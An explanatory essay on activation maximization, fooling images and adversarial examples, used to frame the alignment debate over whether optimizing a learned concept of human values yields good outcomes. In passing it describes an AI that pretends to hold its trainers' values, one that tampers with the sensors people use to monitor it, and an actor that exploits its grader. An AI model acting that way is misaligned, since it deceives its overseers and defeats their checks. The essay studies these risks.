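# Activation maximization and feature visualization as a precedent for optimizing learned concepts

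## How activation maximization works and what it produced without constraints

Activation maximization is a method for studying a trained neural network. A researcher picks part of the network, such as one of its outputs, and uses a computer to search for the input that maximizes that part's activation. For an image network, the result is a picture that people can inspect for clues about what the part responds to. Researchers call this use of the method feature visualization and usually add constraints to the search. The method has a forerunner in neuroscience, according to Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain angles.

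In the computer version, when researchers let the search change pixels freely, it produced pictures that looked like static but scored very high on networks that were good at recognizing objects in photographs. The search produced recognizable pictures only when researchers added constraints. This matters beyond image recognition because an AI system might one day choose its plans by how strongly they activate its own learned concept of something people value, such as honesty or human flourishing. The image experiments are the oldest evidence about what happens when a search maximizes a learned concept.

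### What the search can target

An image enters a network as a list of numbers, three per pixel if it is in colour. The network computes more numbers from these, layer by layer. Each number is computed by a *unit*, which typically takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and applies a simple rule to the result, such as replacing anything negative with zero. A unit's activation is its value for a given input. Training adjusts the weights. AlexNet, a 2012 network used in several of the early experiments, has about 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers, according to *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018).

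AlexNet is a *classifier*. It takes an image and returns a score for each of 1,000 categories. The raw score for a category is its *class logit*, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A *generative model* learns which images are common and can produce new ones. A classifier learns $p(y|x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$, while a generative model also captures $p(x)$, the probability of image $x$ occurring at all. A classifier has to divide its probability among its categories even when the input is a screen of static, and its training never required a low score for images unlike any photograph.

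Single units are obvious targets, but sometimes poor ones. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers therefore often look at combinations of units. The activations of a whole layer form a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and a weighted sum of them measures how far that point lies along some direction. A *feature* is a direction that responds to some property of the input. One way to look for features is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It encodes the activations using only a few active directions out of a large stock, then rebuilds them from that code. Each direction in the stock is a *sparse autoencoder latent*. Activation maximization works on units, logits, features and latents because each yields a number that depends on the input.

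### The objective and the search

Write $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen target when the input is $x$. Activation maximization looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x),$$

the input at which $a$ is largest. The weights of the network stay as training left them.

Researchers often look for $x^*$ among existing photographs, but a photograph contains many things at once, as noted in the 2019 survey. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Building an image from scratch should separate the feature that causes the response from the things that usually appear with it.

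There are far too many possible images to try them all, so the search follows a gradient. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes during training how the error would change with each weight, can also compute how an activation would change with each pixel. Qin and colleagues break the basic algorithm into four steps, which come to this:

1. Fill an image $x_0$ with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient $\partial a/\partial x$, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the target's activation.
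3. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\partial a/\partial x_t$, where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat until the activation reaches a chosen level, stops rising much, or the allotted number of steps runs out.

This is hill-climbing, which isn't guaranteed to find the global maximum. Olah and colleagues found that their images seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the search was still moving, but very slowly. The published images are therefore intermediate points in the search, and nobody has shown that any of them is $x^*$.

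Even "unconstrained" searches nearly always limit the overall magnitude of the pixel values. Without a limit, a first-layer unit that takes a plain weighted sum of pixels has no maximum, since doubling every pixel value doubles a positive sum. The early searches were unconstrained in the sense that nothing pushed the image toward looking natural.

The choice between logits and probabilities also changes the picture. The usual conversion, called softmax, is

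$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}},$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Only differences between logits count. Take three classes whose logits are all 5, so that each has a probability of one third. Raising the first logit to 10 brings its probability to about 99%. Lowering the other two to 0 has exactly the same effect, and an image found that way need contain no more of the first class than before. This is the standard reason for maximizing logits, and Olah and colleagues agree that logits give better-looking pictures, though they suggest that softmax may simply be harder for the search to climb. There is something to be said on the other side. The 2019 survey notes that an image built to raise the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the one for "impala" too, the two antelopes being so alike, and may fail to show what is particular to the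 hartebeest. Maximizing the probability at least penalizes the overlap.

### The first experiments

The method got its name in a 2009 technical report from the University of Montreal, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues. They trained two types of small network without labels on 2.5 million handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and on 100,000 patches of natural images (12 by 12 pixels). Starting from random pixels, they used gradient ascent to increase the activation of units in the second and third layers, and after every step they rescaled the image to the average overall magnitude of the training examples. That was their only constraint. They let individual pixels leave the normal range because keeping them inside it gave worse results.

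The method worked better than the team had expected. For most units, nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar peak activations. Some third-layer units of the digit networks produced shapes that looked like "pseudo-digits", and units trained on the natural patches produced gratings and corners. But on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on a single answer. The team suspected that the method had worked because their images were so simple.

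The same report contains a comparison that deserves more attention than it usually gets. One of the two network types was a generative model, so Erhan and colleagues could switch a unit on, hold it there, and let the network produce images to match. These samples looked like digits. The maximizing images for the same network looked more like pieces of digits. Bayes' rule accounts for the gap:

$$p(\text{on}\,|\,x) = \frac{p(x\,|\,\text{on})\;p(\text{on})}{p(x)}.$$

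Sampling draws typical examples, images that are common when the unit is on and $p(x|\text{on})$ is therefore large. Maximizing looks for a large value of the whole fraction, which has $p(x)$ in its denominator, so an image can score well by being very rare in general, as long as it is somewhat less rare among images that switch the unit on. The two procedures agree only under special conditions.

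Four years later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to a large classifier. Their network had learned from 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, a labelled collection that was then the standard test of image recognition. They maximized a class logit minus a penalty on the total size of the pixel values,

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2,$$

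and began from a blank image, not from noise. The pictures showed several aspects of a class at once: dog faces, fox ears or cup handles, scattered about the frame. When they maximized the probability instead of the logit, the results were less visually prominent. People sometimes cite this work as an early success, and it was, but the penalty already makes it a mildly constrained search.

In the same month, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported two findings that look contradictory in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For the first, they searched only held-out real images for the ones that most activated a given unit. Those images shared a visible feature, such as a rounded stroke at the bottom of a digit. The images that most activated a random direction in the layer also shared a visible feature, which is one reason later researchers stopped treating units as special.

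For the second finding, Szegedy and colleagues varied the pixels. Given a correctly classified image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that made the network classify $x + r$ as $l$, with all pixels kept in the valid range. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard or impossible to see. AlexNet labelled a series of randomly chosen, slightly altered photographs "ostrich". They called such images *adversarial examples*, meaning inputs changed or built so that a network misclassifies them although a person would not. Random noise did far less harm. One digit network was still right 51% of the time when noise made the images barely readable, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples made for one network could also fool another. Those built against one small digit network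 caused errors on 20.3% of cases in a similar one, while stronger random noise caused none. Researchers still study this weakness, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

The apparent contradiction arises because the searches covered different sets of images. A high activation was a good sign that an image had the property in question when the search was limited to real images, but not when it included all possible arrangements of pixels.

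Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, then generated images without starting from a real one. Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which uses no gradients. It keeps the best image found so far for each class, randomly mutates one of them, and replaces the stored image for any class where the mutated image scores higher. One version mutated pixels directly, while another mutated a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give images with symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website had already used such formulas to breed recognizable pictures by picking the ones they liked, so the formulas could produce recognizable images, and the team had hoped they would.

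The table gives the classifiers' median confidence, which is the probability they assigned to the class. The digit classifier was LeNet, which misclassified fewer than 1% of ordinary test digits. The other was a version of AlexNet.

| Images | Classifier | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved pixel by pixel, 200 generations | Digits | 99.99% |
| Evolved as regular patterns, 200 generations | Digits | 99.99% |
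| Evolved pixel by pixel, 20,000 generations | ImageNet | 21.59% |
| Evolved as regular patterns, 5,000 generations | ImageNet | 88.11% |
| Real photographs, all | ImageNet | 60.3% |
| Real photographs, correctly classified | ImageNet | 86.7% |

Hardly any of the evolved images looked like their class to a person who had not been told the answer. The pixel-by-pixel search struggled on ImageNet but still reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes, with images that looked like static. The regular patterns got confidence scores as high as those of real photographs that the network had classified correctly. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on the class probability, which produced mostly unrecognizable images with an average confidence of 99.99%. Adding a penalty like the one Simonyan's group used made the images more recognizable and lowered the average confidence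 to about 98.6%.

The regular patterns contained features of their target classes. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one motif, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The search produced many of the features that separate one class from the other 999, regardless of how the parts fit together. A few of the images resemble their class once one knows the label.

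Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to reject fooling images. They added a "fooling images" class, retrained the network, and evolved new images against it. On digits, they repeated this for fifteen rounds, and the median confidence of new fooling images was still 99.15% at the end. On ImageNet, a single retraining cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the breeding website into the fooling class. It had learned to recognize a style of image rather than what makes something a starfish.

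Their preferred explanation is based on the difference between classifiers and generative models. A classifier divides the space of all images into regions, one per class, and a region can be vastly larger than the part that real photographs occupy. An image far from every boundary gets a confident label even if it is far from every photograph. A model that included $p(x)$ could assign such an image a low probability and discount the label. In 2014 no generative model could handle images on the scale of ImageNet, so they could not test the idea.

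### Where the noise comes from

Gradient ascent in particular favours high-frequency patterns, in which values jump sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues call the result "a kind of neural network optical illusion" and say they do not fully understand it. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains part of it. Image networks apply each small filter at many positions, an operation called convolution, and often move the filter two pixels at a time to save computation. If the filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and its neighbours under only one. In two dimensions the imbalance becomes four to one. Some pixels therefore receive a gradient several times larger than their neighbours do, for reasons unrelated to the image, and this produces a checkerboard. Many networks also have pooling layers,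 which shrink the picture by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Odena and colleagues attribute a second, less regular kind of noise to these layers.

This explanation cannot be complete, because evolutionary search, which uses no gradients, also produced static that a digit classifier labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence. The network must respond to such patterns however the search finds them.

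Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer a reason why it would. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Changing every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though the change in each pixel stays invisible. AlexNet's input has about 155,000 numbers. If the average weight were 0.01 and each number moved by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the score would rise by almost 11. In the three-class example above, a rise of 5 was enough to go from one third to 99%. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing because its effects on the score mostly cancel, which fits what Szegedy's group had seen on digits.

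Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make real networks behave almost like weighted sums because that makes them easier to train. To test this, they computed the gradient once, kept only its signs, and took a single step. This made a more elaborate type of network misclassify 89.4% of digit images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they are convincing on naturally occurring data but a sham on other inputs.

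The static and the invisible changes are thus closely related. According to the 2019 survey, they differ mainly in where the search begins: a search from random pixels tends to reach meaningless images with high scores, while one from a photograph tends to reach an adversarial example. Olah and colleagues write, "Without any constraints on images, we end up with adversarial examples."

They also remark that if the search runs long enough, some of what the unit genuinely detects tends to appear too, though high-frequency patterns dominate the image. This is an observation from practice, with no measurements behind it, but it conflicts with the simplest explanation of the noise, which is that the network never learned the concept. A network may respond both to actual bell peppers and to a certain kind of static, and a search that maximizes only the total response will add whichever increases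 it more easily.

### Extremal Goodhart and the question it raises

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, divided it into four mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The one that concerns activation maximization is *extremal Goodhart*, in which a measure that tracks a goal on ordinary cases stops tracking it at extreme values. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives an abstract version, which plots the goal against the measure for many cases. The points form a tilted cloud in which the two rise together, and a circle around the middle of the cloud marks the limit of what is possible. The case with the highest measure out of a hundred will probably do well on the goal.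 The highest out of a large enough number will lie near the edge of the circle at the far end of the measure's axis, where the goal is only average. The correlation is the same in both searches, but the limit matters more in the larger one.

This is worse than what Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart, where the option that scores highest on an imperfect measure is less good than its score suggests but is still the best bet. How much worse depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that if very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further can go from useless to harmful.

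Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish two ways extremal Goodhart can arise. In a *change in regime*, the world works differently at the extreme. In *model insufficiency*, someone learned the measure from a limited range of cases, where it was only approximately right. Image classifiers are a clear instance of model insufficiency. What people count as a bell pepper does not change when the picture turns to static, but the logit was fitted to photographs, and nothing constrains its value on images so unlike them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that typical outputs avoid the problem and optimizing too hard leads away from them.

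A learned concept of kindness or honesty would also come from a limited range of cases, so it matters whether maximizing a learned concept produces something that resembles good examples of it. With the classifiers of 2013 and 2014, it mostly did not when the search was free to set every pixel. Constraints later produced recognizable pictures from much the same networks, so the argument, which began over the most face-like possible image, is still open about whether the early results reflect a problem with learned concepts in general or only weak classifiers and a careless search.

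## The dispute over the most face-like image

The argument about face-like images grew out of an older one about human values. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that value is fragile. In his view, if a description of what people want leaves out a single component, a machine that carries it out could create a future with almost nothing worth having. One of his examples is boredom. A machine designed to pursue everything people value except variety might repeat one excellent moment forever.

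Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, doubted that such examples tell us much about values that a machine has learned. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), she pointed out that they all involve a person who tries to write down what is valuable and forgets something. She suggested training a system on what human flourishing looks like in many different scenarios, and expected the result to be much closer to the truth. She compared this to generating pictures of faces, which someone could do from a description written by hand or by letting machine learning work out what faces look like. One reader replied that any maximizer would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. Most of the later argument is about whether that reply is right.

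### A test with cats

On another forum where Grace had posted the same text, people argued about what it means for a learned description to be close to the truth. Two descriptions that seem nearly the same to a person may be far apart in a network's internal representation, so closeness depends on which measure of distance one uses. Grace's defenders answered that machine learning is good at learning such measures, and that learned rules handle vision and speech well, where hand-written rules are brittle. They blamed adversarial examples on poor data and said that a network that could also touch things, hear them and see what happened when it acted would end up with roughly the human concept of a tree. Their main opponent was willing to believe this about trees but not about values, and wanted a way to check. He argued that an engineer who has to build the world's largest bridge doesn't rely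 on the fact that smaller bridges have stayed up.

A commenter in this discussion proposed looking at the image that a classifier rates as the most cat-like of all. If it looks like a cat, then by analogy the future that a machine rates highest might be good by human standards too. The commenter reasoned that adversarial examples might not settle the question, because they belong under *adversarial Goodhart*, in which someone with other aims deliberately exploits a measure. An AI that tries to improve the world according to a slightly wrong idea of the good has no such opponent, so its problem would be extremal Goodhart. Adversarial examples prove that a network's concept differs from the human one somewhere, but perhaps only a deliberate search would find those places. The commenter then quoted the passage in *Feature Visualization* about neural network optical illusions and wondered whether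 it already showed that the answer was no, but admitted to not knowing enough about machine learning to be sure.

Nguyen's group was not trying to fool the classifiers of the time, but its search still produced images of static and of repeated motifs. When a search can change pixels freely, the distinction between adversarial and extremal Goodhart offers little reassurance, because plain maximization finds the same failures that an adversary would.

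The same argument has come up in the wider debate about AI safety. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, holds that measures that look roughly fine at first will break down under heavy optimization, citing the failures of Soviet central planning. *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* objects that these are cases of adversarial Goodhart, and that a powerful system's safety properties may not need to withstand an adversary. The objection is fair for the Soviet examples, since factory managers had their own reasons to game a quota. The evolved images are better evidence for Wentworth's view because nobody was trying to game the measure.

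### Grace's faces and Soares's reply

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, returned to faces in a long list of gaps in the argument that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe. She first observed that human values cover a range. People would probably still differ after any amount of reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than some other human in charge of the future. Anyone making the case for catastrophe therefore has to show that the distance between the AI's values and human ones, which she calls $d$, will be too large, not just that the AI's values will be imperfect.

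She expected $d$ to be small because it shrinks as training data grows and because, in the cases she had seen, what AI systems learned was intuitively close to the real thing. She also could not think of a slight error, such as a slightly different concept of justice or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy, that would be disastrous. She made one large exception, which the face analogy does not cover. A system that understood its situation might only pretend to have the values its trainers wanted, and then its real values could be almost anything.

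Yudkowsky's examples of the fragility of value show that value doesn't survive having one of its components set to zero. Grace thought this implied little about smaller errors, the kind she expected from a system trained on a lot of data. Faces could be called fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but machines that learn to make faces don't leave out the nose. She printed eight computer-generated portraits from the website thispersondoesnotexist.com without picking the best. Almost none of the site's faces had anything obviously wrong with them, although she had once seen one made of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, just as a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace suspected that people had reached their conclusion about fragility in 2009, when the plan seemed closer to writing values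 down, and had not revisited it since.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in a comment that Grace should wake him "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Grace had shown random outputs of a face generator, whereas Soares wanted the image that a machine would rate as most like a face out of all possible images.

The comment started a long argument, at first over what it meant. Soares had also used the phrase "the faciest possible thing", and one commenter saw two ways to read it. Soares might have meant the picture that a face generator makes from its most probable input. The input is a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, drawn from bell curves centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. The commenter posted the picture that a well-known generator, StyleGAN2-ADA, made from that list, and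 it was a perfectly normal face. Alternatively, Soares might have meant the image that gets the highest face score from a classifier. The commenter didn't see why that should matter, because people don't use these models that way.

Soares's defenders said that he had meant the face score, and that it matters because people would want a powerful AI to make the world good. To do that, they argued, the AI would need some way of scoring possible outcomes, and it would look for outcomes that score highly. They said people avoid using face models to search for the highest-scoring images because they know what images they would get.

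### Typical, most probable and best

The two sides were talking about three different things that one can ask of a model. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a generative model assigns to an item $x$, and let $s(x)$ be the score that some judge gives it. One can draw a random sample from $p$, look for the most probable item, or look for the item with the highest score:

$$x \sim p(x), \qquad \arg\max_x\, p(x), \qquad \arg\max_x\, s(x).$$

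A model's most probable item can be very different from a random sample. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, which is about eleven million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But it almost never occurs, because there are so many sequences with roughly 60 heads that practically every run of tosses produces one of them.

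One of Soares's defenders made the same point with essays. The most probable essay, according to a model of human essays, would be a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated. That essay would be neither typical nor good, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to write a very good one. A supply of typical essays wouldn't help much either. The writer needs a judge of quality reliable enough to be worth satisfying.

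The all-zeros face is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If a generator takes 512 numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve, a random list of them nearly always lies about 22.6 units (the square root of 512) from zero. The all-zeros list is the most probable one, but it is quite unlike the lists the generator normally receives. The most probable list also need not produce the most probable picture, since a generator can map a wide region of lists to nearly identical pictures and a narrow region to many different ones. It is reassuring that the generator works well at this unusual point, but the result has no bearing on the highest face score, because the picture was made without a judge.

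Judging is harder than generating, because a judge has to be right about whatever a search turns up. Suppose a judge of faces is wrong about one image in a million and gives those images its highest score. A set of a thousand random images has about a 0.1% chance of including one of these mistakes. A search that scores ten million random images and keeps the best will return a mistake more than 99.99% of the time. The judge's error rate is the same in both cases, and is excellent by the usual standards. Gradient ascent makes the problem worse, because it moves directly toward high scores instead of finding them by chance.

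Other critics of Grace's analogy connected this with the stakes. A face generator that produces a monster once in a million tries does no damage, and its makers can use the monster to improve it. But if a system's decisions could have unlimited consequences, a low average error rate doesn't limit the harm, because a single error might be catastrophic. The eight portraits and the neon green goo can't settle whether such errors exist, though if anything the goo suggests that they do.

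The way the website's portraits were made helps Grace's case. They came from a *generative adversarial network*, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real, so training does reward it for raising the discriminator's score. It doesn't end up producing static because the discriminator keeps learning too, and soon learns to reject images that exploit its mistakes.

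One commenter predicted that the faces would turn strange if someone froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. If that is right, Grace's good faces depended on continuing to train the discriminator. The same problem could arise in reinforcement learning, where many systems train an *actor*, which chooses actions, against a *critic*, which estimates how well they will turn out. Once people stop supplying the critic with labels, the actor may start to exploit it.

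### Planning by sampling

The most determined defender of Grace's analogy accepted that maximizing a face score gives bad images, and argued that an AI would not have to plan that way. By 2022 the leading image generators were *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. They don't look for the image that best fits a request. They draw a sample from the images that fit it. An AI could plan in the same way, by drawing from the plans that a model considers realistic and a judge considers good:

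$$p(\text{plan}\,|\,\text{good}) \;\propto\; p(\text{plan})\; p(\text{good}\,|\,\text{plan}).$$

The first factor on the right is a model of which plans are realistic, and the second is the judge. An absurd plan that the judge rates highly will be sampled only if the first factor gives it enough probability. More computing power makes the samples more accurate, but does not by itself push them toward the absurd plan the judge rates highest.

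This is a valid reply, but how much protection it gives depends on how the two factors are balanced. People who use such models often give the judge extra weight by raising the second factor to a power $w$. Suppose the judge gives an ordinary plan a 50% chance of being good and a bizarre one a 99.9% chance, while the model of realistic plans considers the bizarre one a million times less probable. With $w = 1$, the ordinary plan is about 500,000 times as likely to be sampled. That advantage roughly halves each time $w$ rises by 1, and at $w = 20$ the two plans are about equally likely. Beyond that the bizarre plan is more likely, and as $w$ grows without limit the procedure becomes a search for the plan the judge rates highest among all those the model doesn't rule out entirely. The defender of sampling acknowledged that giving the judge more weight in planners of this kind produces plans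 that score higher but are less and less realistic.

Grace's faces and Soares's image lie at opposite ends of a scale, and one can choose a point in between. Soares's side replied that staying close to the model of realistic plans, even partway, gives up some quality in return for typicality. They said little is lost with faces, because a typical face is what people want. They proposed testing this by asking for faces from a model that had never seen any, which they expected to go badly. They also thought that most good futures would look odd to us now, and that a planner that stuck to familiar plans would never reach them.

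The reply was that the model of realistic plans need not come from human behaviour. An AI could simulate the results of many possible actions, including ones no person would think of, and learn from those simulations which plans are realistic. People also manage to plan for unfamiliar futures. As the planner improved, its makers could retrain the judge along with it, as happens with the two networks behind the portraits. But the judge might not keep up, because the people who train it have to recognize a good outcome, and that is harder with the state of the world than with a face.

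The defender of sampling also thought that Soares was worried about the wrong kind of failure. On this view, a grotesque face corresponds to an unrealistic plan, which simply wouldn't work. The dangerous failure would be like asking for a picture of a happy person and getting a lifelike picture of a corpse, which is what a powerful generator would produce if its judge were too weak to tell the two apart. The distinction is useful but less reassuring than it seems, because "unrealistic" can mean either that a plan couldn't be carried out or that it leads to something unlike anything seen before. The static that fooled the classifiers was unrealistic only in the second sense, since any screen can display it. A plan that was unrealistic only in that sense would work, but it would produce something nobody wanted.

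This dispute stems from a disagreement about whether an AI would maximize anything. Grace argues elsewhere in her essay that a system can reliably bring about a result without searching for new and strange ways to achieve it, and that customers may prefer such systems if strict maximizers tend to have nasty side effects. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, would go further and design agents that do not try to satisfy a grader at all. Soares's defenders think hard enough tasks will require new methods anyway, because a machine that reliably does something nobody has ever managed to do must have found a new way to do it, whatever one calls the process.

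### When a small error is harmless

Two researchers who wrote a detailed reply to Grace conceded that she was right about one kind of small error. Let $U$ be the true value of an outcome and $U'$ the value that a machine has learned, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$ for any outcome at all. Write $x^*$ for the outcome that is truly best and $x'$ for the one that the machine prefers. Then

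$$U(x') \;\ge\; U'(x') - \epsilon \;\ge\; U'(x^*) - \epsilon \;\ge\; U(x^*) - 2\epsilon.$$

The outer steps hold because the error is never more than $\epsilon$, and the middle one holds because the machine prefers $x'$. The machine loses at most $2\epsilon$, however hard it searches. If the errors in learned values are bounded in this way, Grace's conclusion follows regardless of the optimizer's strength.

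They did not expect errors of this kind. Training can make $U'$ accurate on the cases that people look at but badly wrong elsewhere, and the average error may still be tiny. Their example was a machine that tampers with the sensors people use to monitor it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. If the trainers reward whatever looks good to them, the learned values may be right in every normal situation and still give the tampering the highest score. Grace's cases of mild disagreement, such as a slightly different concept of justice, are harmless because people who disagree about justice would all object to the tampering once they knew about it.

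They also argued that the face generator shows only that AI can produce more examples of something it has already seen. AI has no examples of superhuman performance to learn from, so the obvious way to get beyond human performance is to optimize against a judge. Optimizing for the "faciest" image against the judges of 2022 did not produce a face.

Joe Carlsmith treats extremal Goodhart as the formal core of the claim that value is fragile, and the bound above helps to show what that involves. If the learned measure and the true one are unrelated across most of the set that a strong optimizer searches, then a top score on the learned measure carries no information about true value, and the best guess is that the outcome is about as valuable as one picked at random. Just as a random arrangement of pixels is static, a random arrangement of matter would presumably contain nobody who could enjoy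 it.

This argument depends entirely on the assumption that the measures become unrelated, which the image experiments only partly support. Evolved images such as the "baseball" contained features of their classes, so the connection between the classifier's score and the classes was only partly lost, even for images far from any photograph.

How much harm an error does also depends on what the optimizer is able to change. One of the people who had discussed Grace's first post offered a toy model of this. Near the best possible state of the world $W^*$, the value of a slightly different state is roughly

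$$u(W^* + \delta) \approx u(W^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two states and $H$ is a table of second derivatives that records how sharply value falls off in each direction. Some directions are nearly flat, because people hardly care about them. Others are steep. If circumstances restrict the machine to flat directions, a mistaken goal does little damage, and if they allow it to move along steep ones, a small mistake can cost a great deal. The author admitted that the model had a long list of problems, the most obvious being that it describes only small departures from an ideal state. Still, it explains why people who agree about how accurate a learned concept is can disagree about whether value is fragile: they may be imagining machines with different amounts of freedom.

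Some participants thought that the comparison missed the point. They said a highly capable AI would understand human values as well as it understands chemistry, and the danger is that it won't care about them. Others answered that in 2009 it was far from obvious that machines would learn such complicated things before they became dangerous, and that Grace was right to count this as good news. Both views can be true. The most face-like image is irrelevant if a machine merely knows what people value, because no search then optimizes for the learned concept. It becomes relevant when someone tries to make the machine care by directing its planning toward that concept.

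### What would settle it

It matters whether a natural-looking image comes from the concept or from the *prior*, the model of what is ordinary. Grace's portraits look natural because the generator learned what photographs of faces look like, but Soares was asking about the judge on its own. When a search that combines the two produces a good picture, the prior may be the main reason it looks good, and the picture may be little evidence of which image the judge alone would rate most face-like. To separate their effects, one can gradually weaken the prior and see when the pictures stop making sense, or keep the prior and replace the judge with a better or worse one.

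The two sides also disagree about whether training can repair a concept. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the fear that a network which seems to recognize birds has really learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. Grace's defenders expect richer data and repeated retraining to smooth out the set. Early evidence from the digit classifiers that Nguyen's group retrained was discouraging, but those networks were small, and adding a category for fooling images is a crude remedy. If a network can learn to withstand deliberate attacks, and the images that activate it most strongly then start to look right, Soares's challenge is much weaker.

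It is also unclear whether text behaves like images. A search over pixels can change an image by invisible amounts, and thousands of these tiny changes can add up to a large one. An AI that plans in words can't do this, because every change to its plan replaces a whole word or part of one. Strange results are still possible, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 entries, and nearly all of them are gibberish that no judge has been trained on.

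Even if sampling stays safe, typical results may not be good enough. They are good enough for portraits, and probably for much paid work, where a client would be happy with a competent example of a familiar kind of thing. But people also hope that AI will do what nobody has done, such as preventing all disease. A planner that samples from familiar plans will rarely propose one that could achieve this, so its owners will be tempted to give the judge more weight.

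## The argument against maximizing an internal evaluation at all

Both sides of the dispute over faces wanted to know how good a learned evaluator must be before a machine can safely search for the outcome that the evaluator scores highest. Alex Turner, who wrote part of his argument with Garrett Baker in 2022, thought nobody should build a machine that searches this way. He agreed that a strong search finds plans that the evaluator wrongly scores highly, and he doubted that any amount of work on the evaluator would prevent this. But he blamed the design, because he thought a machine could have a goal, such as making diamonds, without searching for the plan with the highest diamond score.

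### Actors and graders

In the design Turner criticizes, an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* scores them, for instance by estimating how many diamonds each would produce. The actor's only aim is a high score. The grader can be a physical device that the actor could tamper with, a calculation inside the AI, or even a hypothetical calculation, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after thinking about it for a while. Turner doesn't object to giving scores during training. A trainer who rewards a system for touching a diamond changes its weights, and the trained system may or may not end up caring about scores.

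The more plans a search covers, the more the grader tends to overrate the one it scores highest, an effect that decision theorists call the *optimizer's curse*. The effect is fairly mild with ordinary random noise. If all plans are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the grader overrates the highest-scoring of three plans by about 0.85 points on average, and the highest-scoring of a million by about 4.9.

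Turner expects much larger errors, because a plan can contain things that distort the judgement of it. He imagines a mother who gets her son to care about how she would rate his behaviour, rather than about behaving well. At first he works hard, since she rates hard work highly. Then he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that keeps him near the teacher. As he gets cleverer, he discovers that some odd scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her give a rating of ten million, when the usual rating is eight or nine. With ten options at each of 20 steps there are $10^{20}$ plans, and a thorough search would find the scribbles if any of those plans included them.

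One of Turner and Baker's cases amounts to activation maximization. An AI has a human-like concept of a diamond and scores each plan by how strongly the predicted result activates that concept. The highest-scoring plan makes whatever objects activate the concept most and, like the evolved "baseball", these need not be real examples of the concept.

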